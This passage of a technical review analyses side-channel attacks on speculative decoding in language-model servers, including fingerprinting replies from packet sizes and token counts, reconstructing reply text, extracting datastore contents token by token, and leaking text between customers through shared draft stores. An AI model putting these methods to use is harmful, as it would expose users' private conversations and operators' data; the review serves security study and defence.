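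The packet-size attack also used timing, since it relied on arrival times to decide which packets belonged together. An observer who can group packets this way can also count the packets in each group, and so learn how many tokens each step yielded without using packet sizes. Wei and colleagues did not try this, but Zhang and colleagues did something very similar in *NetEcho*, although they took the counts partly from the text of the replies. On a vLLM server that used speculation and sent tokens separately, the number of tokens in each group was enough to pick the right disease out of ten 77.7% of the time. Wei and colleagues' timing classifier instead received the raw gaps in order, so one extra token early in the reply shifts every later gap. The 14.4% therefore measures how well raw gaps work as a fingerprint, and another method using the same arrival times might do considerably better.

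The choice of classifier also made a large difference. With a Gaussian mixture model instead of a random forest, the attack identified 27.2% of the questions from packet sizes at temperature 0.3 and only 7.2% at 0.6.

Packet sizes also helped the attack by revealing word lengths. Padding packets to equal size lowered the accuracy of the attack on lookahead decoding by 40 points, but Wei and colleagues report no such test for EAGLE. It is therefore unknown how much of the 77.6% accuracy comes from the number of accepted tokens. Padding could lower it slightly or remove most of it.

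The 55-millisecond rule may also have merged the output of several steps into one group. Llama 3 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes, which an A100 can read from its memory in roughly 10 milliseconds, so a step on an otherwise idle server may well have taken less than 55. Wei and colleagues don't give the duration. If steps were shorter than 55 milliseconds, the trace recorded how much text the server produced in each short stretch of time, not in each step. Such a trace can still identify a reply, but it is less detailed than a step trace and depends on how fast the server is running.

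That matters for the results under heavy load, which are the weakest part of the comparison. The packet-size scores are identical with and without load, at all four temperatures and for both classifiers. New replies would have moved them by a few points. Wei and colleagues almost certainly kept the same recordings and changed only the gaps, drawing the time per step from a log-normal distribution, a bell curve stretched on one side so that a few steps take very long. They therefore assumed that load doesn't affect packet sizes.

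The assumption is reasonable when a server puts each step in one packet. It is doubtful when a server sends tokens separately, because the observer then has to work out from arrival times which tokens were generated together, and load would disturb those times. A busy server may also word its replies slightly differently or stop speculating. Load probably disturbs timing more than packet size, but this test can't show by how much.

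### Recovering the text of a reply

Wei and colleagues treat uneven groups of tokens as a leak. In *NetEcho*, Zhang and colleagues list the same feature of vLLM as a defence. They call it passive because it hides something from an eavesdropper, though it wasn't designed to.

Sending several tokens in one packet hides their individual lengths, which Weiss and colleagues had used to reconstruct parts of chatbots' replies. If three tokens share a packet, the observer learns only their total length. Twelve characters can be divided among three tokens in 55 ways, and many different words fit each division.

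*NetEcho* tries to recover the text anyway. The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker uses the service as an ordinary customer, sending thousands of prompts on the expected subjects and storing each conversation with its packet trace.
2. A trained model compares the victim's trace with the stored ones and picks out the conversations most likely to resemble the victim's.
3. A language model on the attacker's own machine reads those conversations and writes a similar reply, under the constraint that its tokens must match the lengths in the trace. For bundled tokens, only the total for each group has to match.
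4. A second language model guesses what the victim asked. The attacker sends the guesses to the real service, compares the new traces with the victim's, and adds the closest ones to the store for another round. There are three rounds.

Zhang and colleagues tested three pairs of services, each with one version that sent tokens separately and one that bundled them. The table shows how often they picked the right subject from ten options, and how closely the recovered reply matched the real one character by character, where 1 is a perfect match.

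| Service and task | Subject, separate | Subject, bundled | Text match, separate | Text match, bundled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, medical | 98.2% | 93.7% | 0.449 | 0.376 |
| DeepSeek-V3, legal | 92.9% | 88.7% | 0.896 | 0.707 |
| GPT-4o, medical | 92.0% | 73.0% | 0.845 | 0.474 |
| GPT-4o, legal | 89.2% | 80.7% | 0.857 | 0.493 |
| vLLM with speculation, medical | 91.6% | 87.4% | 0.480 | 0.326 |
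| vLLM with speculation, legal | 89.6% | 85.6% | 0.940 | 0.719 |

Bundling made the text harder to recover in every row. On DeepSeek and vLLM, where bundle size depends on how many tokens are accepted, it lowered the attacker's score for identifying the subject by only four or five points. The vLLM comparison is imperfect because the server used a draft length of six for separate tokens and three for bundled ones, but the DeepSeek comparison used the same model on both sides and shows the same pattern.

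For medical replies from the bundled vLLM server, the attack started from stored conversations on the right subject but recovered hardly any of the exact wording. Its final text was only 10% closer to the real reply than the stored conversations were when measured by characters, and 3% closer by a measure of similar meaning. It shared 12% fewer words with the real reply than they did.

On the legal task, the same server leaked much more. Compared with the stored replies, the recovered replies were 72% closer to the originals by characters and shared 29% more words with them. The legal replies were probably easier to predict. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker's language model the victim's actual prompt, its reply scored 0.42 for similarity to the real one on the legal task and 0.27 on the medical one. These figures also favour the attacker somewhat, since the attacker's machine ran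 the same model as the vLLM server. Swapping in a smaller model that splits text into tokens in a similar way lowered the first-round scores on the bundled legal replies by about 3%.

Zhang and colleagues report a much higher success rate, 78.6% for the bundled medical conversations and about 95% for the legal ones. They count an attack as successful if the recovered prompt and reply are on average at least 50% similar to the originals. That is a low bar for this data, because an attacker could meet it by finding another patient with the same disease. Before any text recovery, the replies in the stored medical conversations already scored 0.54 for shared words and 0.86 for meaning. The prompts, which all followed a similar format, scored 0.85 and 0.94.

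### Why bundling hides words but not questions

A packet that holds twelve characters might contain "Drink plenty", "See a doctor" or "Mumps causes", and the observer can't tell which. Later packets narrow the choice only a little, because each also fits many phrases. The observer has to find a whole reply that makes sense and matches every packet's character count.

An observer who has already recorded the reply to a question about mumps can recognize that reply by its packet sizes and read the words from the recording. If packets in unrelated replies were equally likely to have any of ten sizes, two unrelated replies would agree on six packets in a row only once in a million times. A match with the recording therefore identifies the question, even though the sizes alone would not reveal the text.

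This explains why the same uneven bundles can protect a reply in one study and expose it in the other. Wei and colleagues only had to recognise which of 50 known questions had been asked. Zhang and colleagues mostly faced conversations they had not recorded, where the bundles left too many possible wordings.

The last stage of *NetEcho* blurs this distinction. The attacker sends guessed prompts to the service and records each reply, and a good guess produces a trace close to the victim's. On the bundled legal replies, the text match rose from 0.45 after the first attempt to 0.72 after three rounds. Bundling doesn't stop an attacker from checking guesses, so it protects least where the likely questions are easy to guess. Zhang and colleagues spent about $55 on commercial models and used roughly 150 hours of graphics-processor time to attack 1,200 conversations.

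Even this partial protection often disappears before the reply reaches the user. Zhang and colleagues found that common software for building chat websites unpacks the bundles and sends the tokens one at a time, so that the text appears smoothly on the screen. A clinic that runs vLLM behind such a website would send its patients separate tokens in quick bursts, much like the traffic from Wei and colleagues' modified server. An eavesdropper on a patient's network could then measure the length of each token as well as the number in each burst.

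## Extracting the text and settings behind the guesses

An ordinary customer can also learn what the drafter's stored text contains from the accepted tokens in their own replies, without intercepting anyone's traffic. Wei and colleagues tried this on REST, whose replies they had also identified almost perfectly from packet sizes, and collected about 200,000 different token sequences in three hours.

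### How REST finds its guesses

*REST* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) replaces the small draft model with a search of stored text. It used one store built from 774,000 chat conversations and another built from 2.7 million samples of Python code. With target models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the chat store made generation 1.6 to 1.8 times faster, and the code store made it 2.1 to 2.4 times faster. Neither store needed any training.

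For every position in its text, the store records the tokens before that position and the tokens after it. A step goes as follows:

1. The server takes the last 16 tokens of the text so far and looks for the same 16 tokens in the store. If there is no match, it tries the last 15, then the last 14, until it finds one.
2. It collects the tokens that followed each match and arranges them in a tree, in which continuations that begin alike share a branch. It counts how often each branch occurs and keeps the most frequent ones.
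3. The target model checks the whole tree in one run. It chooses its own token at each position, and the server accepts draft tokens as long as a branch contains the same choices.

Suppose the reply so far ends in "thank you for your", which occurs 80 times in the store. The next words are "patience while we" 40 times, "patience today" 10 times and "order" 30 times. The tree then has a branch for "patience" with a count of 50, which splits into "while we" and "today", and a branch for "order" with a count of 30. If the target model chooses "patience", "while" and "the", the step yields three tokens.

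A customer who sees those three tokens arrive together can conclude that "patience while" is in the store. The target model supplied "the", so its appearance isn't evidence that it is in the store too. A careful attacker therefore leaves out the last token of every group.

### 200,000 sequences in three hours

Wei and colleagues kept the set-up from their medical tests, with Vicuna 7B as the target model and a store of 120,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. They tried three kinds of prompt. One asked for random paragraphs. Another asked for paragraphs containing words from the 10,000 most common English words. The third asked the model to continue phrases that the attack had already found in the store. The table gives the number of different sequences found, averaged over three runs.

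| Prompts asked for | After 20 minutes | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random paragraphs | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| Paragraphs with common words | 31,000 | 190,000 |
| Continuations of leaked phrases | 35,000 | 200,000 |

Prompting with random paragraphs yielded 1,000 new sequences a minute at first but only about 300 a minute after that. The other two kinds of prompt still averaged about 1,000 a minute after the first 20 minutes.

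Wei and colleagues conclude that feeding leaked phrases back into the prompts amplifies the leak. However, the gain over using common words was only about 5% after three hours, and most of the improvement over random paragraphs came from making the model write about more varied topics.

### What a leaked sequence reveals

The number of sequences is a poor measure of how much of the store leaked, because the sequences must have been short. Wei and colleagues don't report their lengths, but He and colleagues measured about 65 tokens per second for REST with the same target model on a different graphics processor. At that speed, three hours of output is about 700,000 tokens, or 3.5 tokens for each of the 200,000 sequences, including one from the target model. Wei and colleagues report a leak of more than 25 tokens per second, or 270,000 tokens in three hours, which also fits short sequences.

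If the ShareGPT conversations averaged 1,000 tokens each, the datastore held 120 million tokens and the attack extracted less than 1% of them. Wei and colleagues' claim that a malicious user can "reliably extract" the datastore goes further than this result supports.

Many short sequences also reveal nothing, because an attacker can assume that any large store of English text contains a phrase such as "in order to". Wei and colleagues did not count how many of their sequences were unusual enough to distinguish this store from another. They could have done so by running the same prompts against a store built from different conversations, or by planting made-up sentences in the store and checking whether any came out.

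Speculation doesn't change the target model's probabilities, so a server without a store could have written anything the customer reads. But speculation lets the customer tell whether the store contains each run of words. Private text can leak only if the model writes it, and the model will rarely do that unless it learned the text in training or the customer supplies it.

The test favoured the attack in this respect. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ShareGPT conversations, so it would naturally write phrases like those in the store. A general-purpose model using a store of one company's internal documents would be less likely to write the company's private phrases on its own.

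REST would be much better at confirming a guess. An attacker can ask the model to repeat a particular sentence and see whether it arrives in long groups. If the sentence is rare, long groups are good evidence that the datastore contains it. A publisher could use this method to check whether a company had put its articles into a datastore.

An attacker who can confirm guesses can also extract text token by token, because a draft can fail at any token. Suppose the store contains "The door code for the Brandt house is 731904" and each digit is one token. An attacker who knows the beginning asks the model to write the sentence with a code starting with 1, then with 2, and so on. REST proposes 7 every time. A wrong digit replaces the rejected 7 and ends its group, while a 7 arrives with at least one more token after it. Each digit takes at most ten attempts, so the full code takes at most 60,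 compared with up to a million for guessing it all at once.

Wei and colleagues did not test this. It would require a model that writes exactly what the prompt asks for, and an attacker who already knows the words before the secret. Those words must also be distinctive. If the attacker knows only "code is", REST finds every sentence in the store with that phrase and proposes the most common continuations, which probably won't include 731904.

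### Reading the settings of lookahead decoding

Lookahead decoding uses a cache of short phrases that the target model generates alongside the reply, instead of a fixed store. Each token in the cache has a list of up to G phrases that can follow it, each N − 1 tokens long. At every step the server looks up the last token of the reply so far, has the target model check the phrases on that token's list and keeps the best match. When a list is full, a new phrase replaces the one that has gone unused for longest.

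Wei and colleagues worked out N and G from outside the system. To find N, they asked the model to repeat the letter A 60 times, which is so predictable that the drafts should always succeed. A step in this system can output at most N − 1 tokens. With N set to 4, 5 and 6, the largest steps had 3, 4 and 5 tokens, so an attacker can find N by adding one to the number of tokens in the largest step.

To find G, the number of phrases the table keeps for each first word, they asked the model to repeat a series of sentences that all began with "I run" and continued differently. The word after "run" can be guessed correctly only if the right phrase is still on the list for "run". When G was 3, the list could hold the phrases from two or three sentences, and the drafts succeeded throughout after the first few tokens. With four sentences, the guess for the word after "run" failed every time, because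 the model repeated the sentences in a fixed order and each phrase had been dropped from the list by the time it was needed again.

| Next word the model writes | On the list for "run" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| to | as, with, from | Missing, so "to" replaces "as" |
| as | with, from, to | Missing, so "as" replaces "with" |
| with | from, to, as | Missing, so "with" replaces "from" |
| from | to, as, with | Missing, so "from" replaces "to" |

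The server always discards the phrase the model needs next. Each sentence was seven tokens long, so every seventh token arrived alone. An attacker who adds one sentence at a time first sees this pattern at G + 1 sentences.

The method is simple and should work for other values, although Wei and colleagues show it only for these. Leaking the settings does little harm compared with leaking anyone's text. Operators of open-source servers often keep the published defaults, although Wei and colleagues describe such settings as a company's intellectual property. The settings might be more useful for preparing a fingerprinting attack, since an attacker practicing on a copy of a service needs the copy to draft in the same way.

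### Stores that fill up with users' replies

REST's operator chooses the text in the store and can leave out private documents. Some newer drafters automatically add text from replies the server has just generated.

Oliaro, Jia and colleagues (2024) designed such a method, *SuffixDecoding*, for AI agents, which often produce nearly the same output many times. An agent that corrects a program, for example, writes most of it again on every attempt. The server keeps two suffix trees, in which every path from the root is a sequence of tokens that has occurred before. One tree covers the current request, including its prompt, and a global tree holds the outputs of earlier requests. The researchers estimate that a typical server has enough ordinary memory for the global tree to hold about a month of generated text.

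The server matches the last p tokens of the reply against both trees and estimates each continuation's probability from how often it has occurred. Suppose "your order has" has been followed by "shipped" six times, "arrived" three times and "been" once. The estimates are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If "today" came after "shipped" in five of the six cases, the estimate for "shipped today" is 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. The server adds the most likely tokens to the draft one at a time, up to α × p tokens. The operator usually sets α between 1 and 4. The sum of a draft's estimates predicts how many of its tokens will pass, and the server uses the draft with the highest sum.

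When the last eight tokens match only one earlier reply, this rule gives every following token an estimate of 1, because the server has no record of any other continuation. With α at 2, the server then proposes the next 16 tokens of that reply. An attacker who knows how a private sentence begins can therefore probe it as easily as a common one.

Several widely used packages offer drafters that reuse earlier text, and they differ in whether requests share it.

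| Software and method | What the drafter reuses | Shared between requests |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, suffix decoding | The request's own text and finished replies | Yes, unless the operator turns off the store of finished replies |
| ArcticInference, suffix decoding | The request's own text and finished replies | Yes, through the global tree |
| llama.cpp, ngram-mod | The next token after each phrase it has seen | Yes |
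| llama.cpp, ngram-map | Phrases in the current context | No |
| TensorRT-LLM, n-gram | Phrases in a pool | The operator chooses |
| SGLang, n-gram | A cache of previous tokens | Unclear |

The clearest documentation is *Suffix Decoding*, a page of vLLM's manual. Any request can draft from the shared store of finished replies, which is on by default once an operator selects suffix decoding. The developers note that the number of accepted drafts "shows in decode speed" and advise operators to turn the store off where requests must not influence each other.

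ArcticInference's *Suffix Decoding* documents the designers' own implementation, which has the same global tree of completed requests. llama.cpp, a package popular for running models on personal computers, has an ngram-mod method in which all requests share one pool of about 16 megabytes, "so different requests can benefit from each other". Its ngram-map method searches only the current context. In NVIDIA's *N-Gram Speculative Decoding in TensorRT‑LLM*, a setting called is_public_pool determines whether all requests share one pool or each has its own. SGLang's documentation describes its n-gram drafter as using a cache of previous tokens, which could mean either design.

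Sharing text between requests can leak it only if strangers use the same server. *WAR* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses SuffixDecoding while training an agent and copies each round of new outputs to every machine. One team owns all the text, so this doesn't expose it to anyone else. If a company that sells access to a model did the same, its customers' replies would end up in the same store and could leak from one customer to another.

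vLLM's store may surprise operators who think they have already separated their customers. The package lets them attach a secret value, called a cache salt, to each request, which stops one customer's request from reusing stored computation from another's prompt. The store of finished replies ignores the salt.

A shared store can also affect which words a customer receives. Some customers fix the random seed so that the same request gives the same reply. According to vLLM, this doesn't work with suffix decoding because the drafts come from other finished requests. The probabilities stay the same, but the words drawn can depend on what the server has written for other people. A provider that hid the timing of every step might therefore still leak information through changes in seeded replies.

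### What a test across users would need

No published attack seems to read one user's text from a store filled by another user's replies. When Jones and colleagues reviewed leaks through speculative decoding in October 2026, they named only the work of Carlini and Nasr and of Wei and colleagues. The danger of such an attack is an inference from how these stores work and from Wei and colleagues' results on REST.

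Prompt caches can leak text in a similar way. A server with a prompt cache keeps the computation for the beginning of a prompt and skips that work when another prompt begins the same way. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) placed a request containing a candidate text between two groups of their own short requests and counted the steps in which those short requests finished. If another customer had recently sent the same text, the server had less work and the second group finished sooner. On a single vLLM server replaying recorded traffic at up to half its capacity, one attempt detected texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98. The advantage is the chance of answering "cached" when the text is cached, minus the chance of answering "cached" when it isn't.

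Researchers could use the same comparison to measure the leak from a store of replies. The victim's account would receive a reply containing either a secret sentence or a different sentence of the same length. In both cases, an attacker on a separate account would then make the model write the secret sentence, counting the tokens in each step.

Getting the model to write the sentence is harder here than with REST, because SuffixDecoding and vLLM's version also draft from the request's own prompt. If the attacker asks the model to repeat the sentence, it will arrive in long groups whether or not anyone else's reply contains it. The attacker would have to give the sentence in a form the drafter can't copy, such as with hyphens between its letters, and let the model put it together.

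The sentence must also still be in the store. vLLM's store holds 1 million tokens by default and discards the oldest first. If replies average 300 tokens, the store holds about 3,300 replies, so a server that finishes one reply per second would discard the sentence after about 55 minutes. An attacker would have longer if the store held a month of text.

Other customers' requests would disturb the timing, but if the API sends each step as one message, the attacker can count its tokens directly.

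A store of replies might be even easier to extract text from than a prompt cache. vLLM's prompt cache works in blocks of 16 tokens and matches only from the start of a prompt, so an attacker has to guess at least 16 tokens correctly before detecting a match. The store of replies can match as few as two tokens anywhere in an earlier reply, and a draft can succeed for one token and fail at the next, so an attacker could confirm each token before guessing the next. But the store contains only what the model wrote, so a secret in someone's prompt gets into it only if the reply repeats it, as summaries, corrected letters and agents' database queries often do.

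### Waiting for other people's drafts

Customers who share no stored text may still share a batch, and one request's drafts lengthen the step for every request in the batch. Kozyrakis calls this delay the speculation externality. Only requests with enough accepted tokens recover the lost time. In tests with a 32-billion-parameter model under heavy load, SGLang's default speculation made 31.4% of requests slower than they would have been without it. Kozyrakis's proposed controller, Cadence, reduced that share to 0.53% by limiting the length of each step.

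Cadence is a method for improving performance, and the paper describes no attack. With a fixed draft length, a step's duration mostly reveals how many requests the server is handling.

A controller that changes the amount of drafting could reveal more. In Cadence, the request closest to its limit on lost time determines how long the next step may take for everyone. A request gets close to that limit when its drafts keep failing, so one user's unpredictable reply could shorten everyone's steps. In a batch of 112 requests, an attacker could hardly tell whose reply was responsible, and nobody has yet shown that the effect reveals anything about the reply's content.

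### Rejected drafts that travel to the cloud

An attacker who watches accepted tokens can tell that a draft was rejected but not which words it contained. On an ordinary server, the rejected words never leave the machine. But in some systems, a small model on the user's device writes the drafts and sends them to a large model in the cloud, so the cloud provider receives even the rejected ones.

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of speculative decoding meant to protect private documents. The small model reads the document, while the cloud model sees only the question. In the paper's example, a user asks whether a $5,000 transfer is possible. The small model has read the bank statement and drafts "Yes, your balance of $12,480 covers it". The cloud model, which doesn't have the statement, rejects the draft and replies that the answer depends on the balance.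 The user sees a reply with no private information, but the provider has already received the balance in the rejected draft.

To measure this, Yuan and colleagues hid a random six-digit code in each of 96 documents. The user asked for the code in 48 sessions and about something else in the other 48. The code never appeared in an answer, but in five of the sessions where the user asked for it, all six digits reached the cloud in rejected drafts. This never happened in the other sessions.

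Five out of 48 is about 10%, though with so few sessions the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 23%. The count also leaves out sessions in which the cloud received only part of the code. Each draft was only five tokens long, which may have prevented many codes from arriving whole. The leak depends on what the small model drafts, and Yuan and colleagues prove that it can be total by constructing a pair of models whose answers reveal nothing about the document while the drafts reveal all of it.

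The proposed solution reverses the roles. The cloud model streams its most likely continuation and the probabilities of the leading alternatives, and the device selects which tokens to keep. When the device chooses a different token, it sends back the answer up to that point, and the cloud continues from there. The provider then receives only the question and the answer. Over a network with a 100-millisecond delay, communication for a maths answer takes an estimated 5.4 seconds, compared with 29.6 seconds if the device had to confirm every token separately.

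The answer can still reveal the secret. With no limit on the private document's influence on the answer, the code appeared in the answer in 46 of 48 sessions. Tighter limits kept it out, but on maths problems with hidden numbers they also removed nearly all the benefit of having the document. This method protects the contents of the messages, but Yuan and colleagues do not consider the timing of the messages.

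### Drafting only from text the reader may see

Padding packets does nothing against a customer who attacks through their own replies, because the customer reads the decrypted text and can count the tokens in each group. Sending tokens at a constant rate or grouping several steps together would work better, but both delay the text.

Wei and colleagues recommend putting only public text in the store and removing personal details such as names and addresses from anything private. Using public text solves the problem, because a customer who extracts it could have looked it up anyway. Removing personal details is less reliable, because a letter can identify its writer without a name and business secrets often contain no personal details.

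An operator can instead keep a separate store of replies for each customer. In vLLM, setting the store's size to zero makes each request draft only from its own prompt and output. This is the safest choice, but it loses much of the speed. When Oliaro and colleagues tested the two trees separately on a company's database agents, the global tree was faster than the per-request tree on every task except one, in which the agent mostly copied from its prompt.

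All the outputs in that test came from a single application, so giving each customer a separate store would have kept the same advantage. Sharing a store between customers may help more in open-ended chat, where Oliaro and colleagues found that the speed-up kept growing as they increased the store from 256 to 10,000 earlier outputs, and few individuals have that many.

The store also has to keep individual users' replies separate. Sun and Xiao point out that resellers and apps often serve many users through a single account with the model's provider. A store private to that account would still mix those users' replies, and only the reseller or app can tell the users apart.

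## Which forms of speculation leak most

Wei and colleagues published the widest comparison so far, testing an attack on four drafters, and it seems at first to rank them clearly. In every row of the table, the observer had recorded 30 replies to each of the exact questions the patients asked, and guessing would be right 2% of the time. The last column gives the accuracy when the observer could see only the number of tokens per step.

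| Drafter | Target model | Server | Questions | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 1.0 | Counts only, temp. 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Vicuna 7B | Local | Six templates | 100% | 99.6% | 24.0% |
| BiLD | Llama 2 7B | Local | Identical form | 95.2% | 63.6% | 82.4% |
| Lookahead | TinyLlama 1.1B | Local | Six templates | 91.6% | 61.2% | 51.6% |
| EAGLE | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Remote, vLLM | Six templates | 77.6% | 24.0% | Not tested |

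### Why the table is not a ranking

The paper's abstract gives these accuracies side by side, but BiLD's come from a different set of questions. On the set used for the other three, the accuracy for BiLD was 74.4% at temperature 0.3 and 34.8% at 1.0. That moves BiLD from second place to last at the lower temperature, although it trails EAGLE there by only eight replies out of 250, a gap that chance could easily produce.

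Each drafter was also paired with a different target model. A model that words its answers consistently will produce consistent traces with any drafter, but Wei and colleagues did not measure how much each model's wording varied. The EAGLE test also differed because the observer had to reassemble the steps from packets that arrived over the internet.

Text length is the biggest confounder in this comparison, because packet sizes reflect it too. With counts alone, REST drops from first to last in leakage among the three drafters tested that way.

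Later work has made these differences even less clear. In their survey, Gu and colleagues write that the study reached more than 90% accuracy and extracted a datastore on production vLLM systems. But the study's best accuracy on vLLM was 77.6%, and the datastore it extracted belonged to REST on a local machine.

### How much a step trace can hold

A calculation that leaves out the target model and the network shows how much information the step counts could carry. The server checks a draft as a series of yes-or-no tests and stops at the first failure. If a test passes with probability α, its result carries

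h(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α)

bits. The server always makes the first test, makes the second with probability α, the third with probability α², and so on. A step with a draft of γ tokens therefore carries

h(α) × (1 + α + α² + … + α^(γ−1))

bits. For α = 0.8 and γ = 4, that is 0.72 × 2.95 = 2.13. Dividing by the average number of tokens per step gives the information per token.

| Acceptance rate α | Tokens per step | Bits per step | Bits per token | Bits in a 300-token reply |
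|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 263 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 1.88 | 0.97 | 290 |
| 0.8 | 3.36 | 2.13 | 0.63 | 190 |
| 0.95 | 4.52 | 1.06 | 0.23 | 70 |

A higher acceptance rate, α, can make the signal less informative. At α = 0.95, 81% of steps yield all five tokens, so the outcome is predictable and carries little information. A single step carries the most information when α is about 0.7, because the five possible outcomes are then closest to equally likely. A whole reply carries the most when α is about 0.5, because a less accurate drafter needs more steps to finish the same text.

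Longer drafts increase the information leaked per token only slightly. At α = 0.8, it rises from 0.63 bits with four draft tokens towards 0.72 bits as the draft length grows without limit.

The figures in the last column reflect how many different traces a server could produce, not how much a trace reveals about the question. An observer needs log₂ 50 = 5.6 bits to pick one question out of 50, and the smallest figure is about twelve times that. But if every acceptance were a fresh random draw, two recordings of the same question would differ as much as recordings of two different questions, and all 190 bits at α = 0.8 would be noise.

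So variation between recordings must explain most of the failures, including the drop in BiLD's count-only accuracy on the exact questions from 67.6% at temperature 0.3 to 22.8% at temperature 1.0.

### When the same words give the same steps

A trace can differ between two recordings because the model words its reply differently or because the server splits the same words into different steps. The way the drafter picks its guesses determines whether the split can change.

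In exact speculative decoding, the server accepts a draft token if and only if that token appears in the reply. It rejects a token only if the target model gives it a lower probability than the drafter did, and the replacement rule then can't choose the same token. Yuan and colleagues use this property to show that the probability of the output differing from the draft equals the distance between the two models' distributions.

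The reply and the drafts together determine the trace. If the drafter always proposes the same tokens after the same text, the reply alone determines it.

In the earlier example, the drafter gives "jumped" a probability of 0.5 and the target model gives it 0.8. A drafter that always proposes its top choice proposes "jumped". The step continues if the next word in the reply is "jumped" and ends otherwise, so the observer learns 0.72 bits, all of them about the word.

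A drafter that samples its guess proposes "jumped" only half the time. When "jumped" appears in the reply, it came from an accepted draft five times out of eight and from a replacement the other three. Acceptance now carries 0.88 bits of information, but only 0.12 of them are about the word. The rest is noise that would not repeat in a second recording of the same sentence.

Sampled drafts would weaken a fingerprint less than this example suggests, because an observer with many recordings can still learn how often each step continues. But it shows that two servers running the same models and producing the same replies can leak very different amounts.

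The rules of the four drafters in the attack differ on this point.

| Drafter | How it picks the draft | What passes | Do the same words give the same steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | The most frequent continuations in a fixed store | Tokens that match the target model's own draw | Yes, at any temperature |
| BiLD | The small model's tokens, until its confidence falls too low | Tokens above a fixed cut-off, and the target model's top choice | Only if the small model always takes its top choice |
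| Lookahead | Phrases from a cache that starts from randomly chosen tokens | The phrase that best matches the target model's output | No, because the cache differs between runs |
| EAGLE | Tokens drawn from the drafter's probabilities | Tokens that pass the random test | Only if the drafter takes its top choice, as at temperature 0 |

Whether EAGLE's drafter samples or takes its top choice depends on the server's settings. *Improving Tail-Augmented Speculative Drafting with Hidden State Mixing and Gradient Detach* (2026) describes tests on vLLM in which the drafter took its top choice at temperature 0 and sampled at temperature 1. Wei and colleagues don't report which their vLLM server did. If it sampled, the added randomness would help explain why EAGLE's score fell from 77.6% to 24.0% as the temperature rose.

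Some newer methods add another kind of randomness. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) writes the acceptance test as u × q(x) ≤ p(x), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The server can draw u before the target model runs, which sets in advance how strict the test will be. The paper's method, DICE, uses u to decide which guesses deserve more drafting, and it raises speed by up to 24.6%. The amount of drafting then depends partly on chance, so the same reply could be split into steps differently even more often.

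### What explains REST's score

Wei and colleagues attribute REST's near-perfect score to a higher rate of correct guesses and more stable patterns, which they say come from retrieving guesses from a store. The drafters' rules support the claim about stability, because REST is the only one of the four whose steps are determined by the text at every temperature.

The results contradict the first half. The random-padding test implied about 3.3 bytes of text per packet for REST, 4.5 for BiLD and 5.9 for lookahead decoding. All three target models use the same vocabulary to split text into tokens, so REST's steps almost certainly yielded the fewest tokens.

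REST's trace was thus stable but contained little information. Stability alone can't explain the 100%, because the same stable counts identified only 24% of the questions.

Token lengths are the more likely cause. With about one token per packet, the packet sizes reveal the length of nearly every word in order. A reply about ringworm probably names it in the first sentence, so the lengths of those tokens would appear in about the same place at any temperature. That would explain why the full packet sizes still identified 99.6% of questions at temperature 1.0, when accuracy from the counts had fallen to 8.4%. A test on only the first twenty packets could check this.

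REST could also be made to divide the same reply differently each time, with little loss of speed. On Python problems, the REST paper reports that picking drafts at random from the retrieved passages reduced the average step from 2.65 tokens to 2.51 and made each token take 8% longer. Token lengths would still leak, so this would do little to protect the text unless the operator also padded the packets.

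### Multi-token prediction and EAGLE-3

The four drafters in the attack date from 2023 and 2024. For the drafters that servers use in 2026, the best public evidence of leakage is how many tokens a step yields on different kinds of text. Abramovich and colleagues measure this by counting the tokens in each chunk of a streamed reply, as a customer could. The table shows their results with drafts of three tokens, so a step yields at most four.

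| Drafter | Target model | Mean, temp. 0 | Mean, temp. 1 | Highest category, temp. 0 | Lowest category, temp. 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase lookup | Llama 3.3 70B | 1.41 | 1.37 | Multilingual, 1.91 | Roleplay, 1.15 |
| Small model | Llama 3.3 70B | 2.44 | 1.98 | Coding, 2.72 | Roleplay, 2.14 |
| EAGLE-3 | Llama 3.3 70B | 2.44 | 2.37 | Coding, 3.00 | Multilingual, 1.71 |
| EAGLE-3 | GPT-OSS 120B | 2.25 | 2.07 | Coding and maths, 2.46 | Roleplay, 1.87 |
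| EAGLE-3 | Qwen3-Next | 2.36 | 2.26 | Coding, 3.17 | Roleplay, 1.80 |
| Multi-token prediction | Qwen3-Next | 2.81 | 2.68 | Coding, 3.34 | Roleplay, 2.09 |
| Multi-token prediction | DeepSeek R1 | 2.55 | Not available | Maths, 2.77 | Roleplay, 2.14 |

An observer trying to identify only the topic needs a wide gap between the last two columns. For EAGLE-3, the gap is 1.37 tokens on Qwen3-Next and 0.59 on GPT-OSS 120B, so the same drafter could make topics easy to tell apart on one model and much harder on another.

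Qwen3-Next is the only model here that ran with both EAGLE-3 and multi-token prediction, and the gaps are 1.37 and 1.25 respectively. For the two means, the formula gives about 0.82 bits per token for EAGLE-3 and 0.66 for multi-token prediction. Because the formula assumes a constant acceptance rate, this difference is too small to show which method leaks more.

Multi-token prediction does have a leakage test, the *NetEcho* measurements of token counts from DeepSeek's service. No published attack seems to single out EAGLE-3.

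### Drafters that fill a whole block

DFlash and a newer relative, DFlare, draft a block of up to 15 tokens in one pass. Wu (2026) measured both at temperature 0 in *Ceiling-Clipped Acceptance Histograms Indicate Stranded Speed-up in Block-Diffusion Speculative Decoding*. On the target model Qwen3 8B, DFlare averaged 9.17 tokens per step on competition-style maths problems and 5.00 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat questions. DFlash averaged 8.03 and 4.22.

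Assuming a constant acceptance rate, DFlare's averages correspond to rates of about 0.92 for maths and 0.81 for chat. A 300-token reply would then hold about 117 bits for maths and 211 for chat, so the chat reply would be easier to fingerprint even though the drafter predicts it less accurately.

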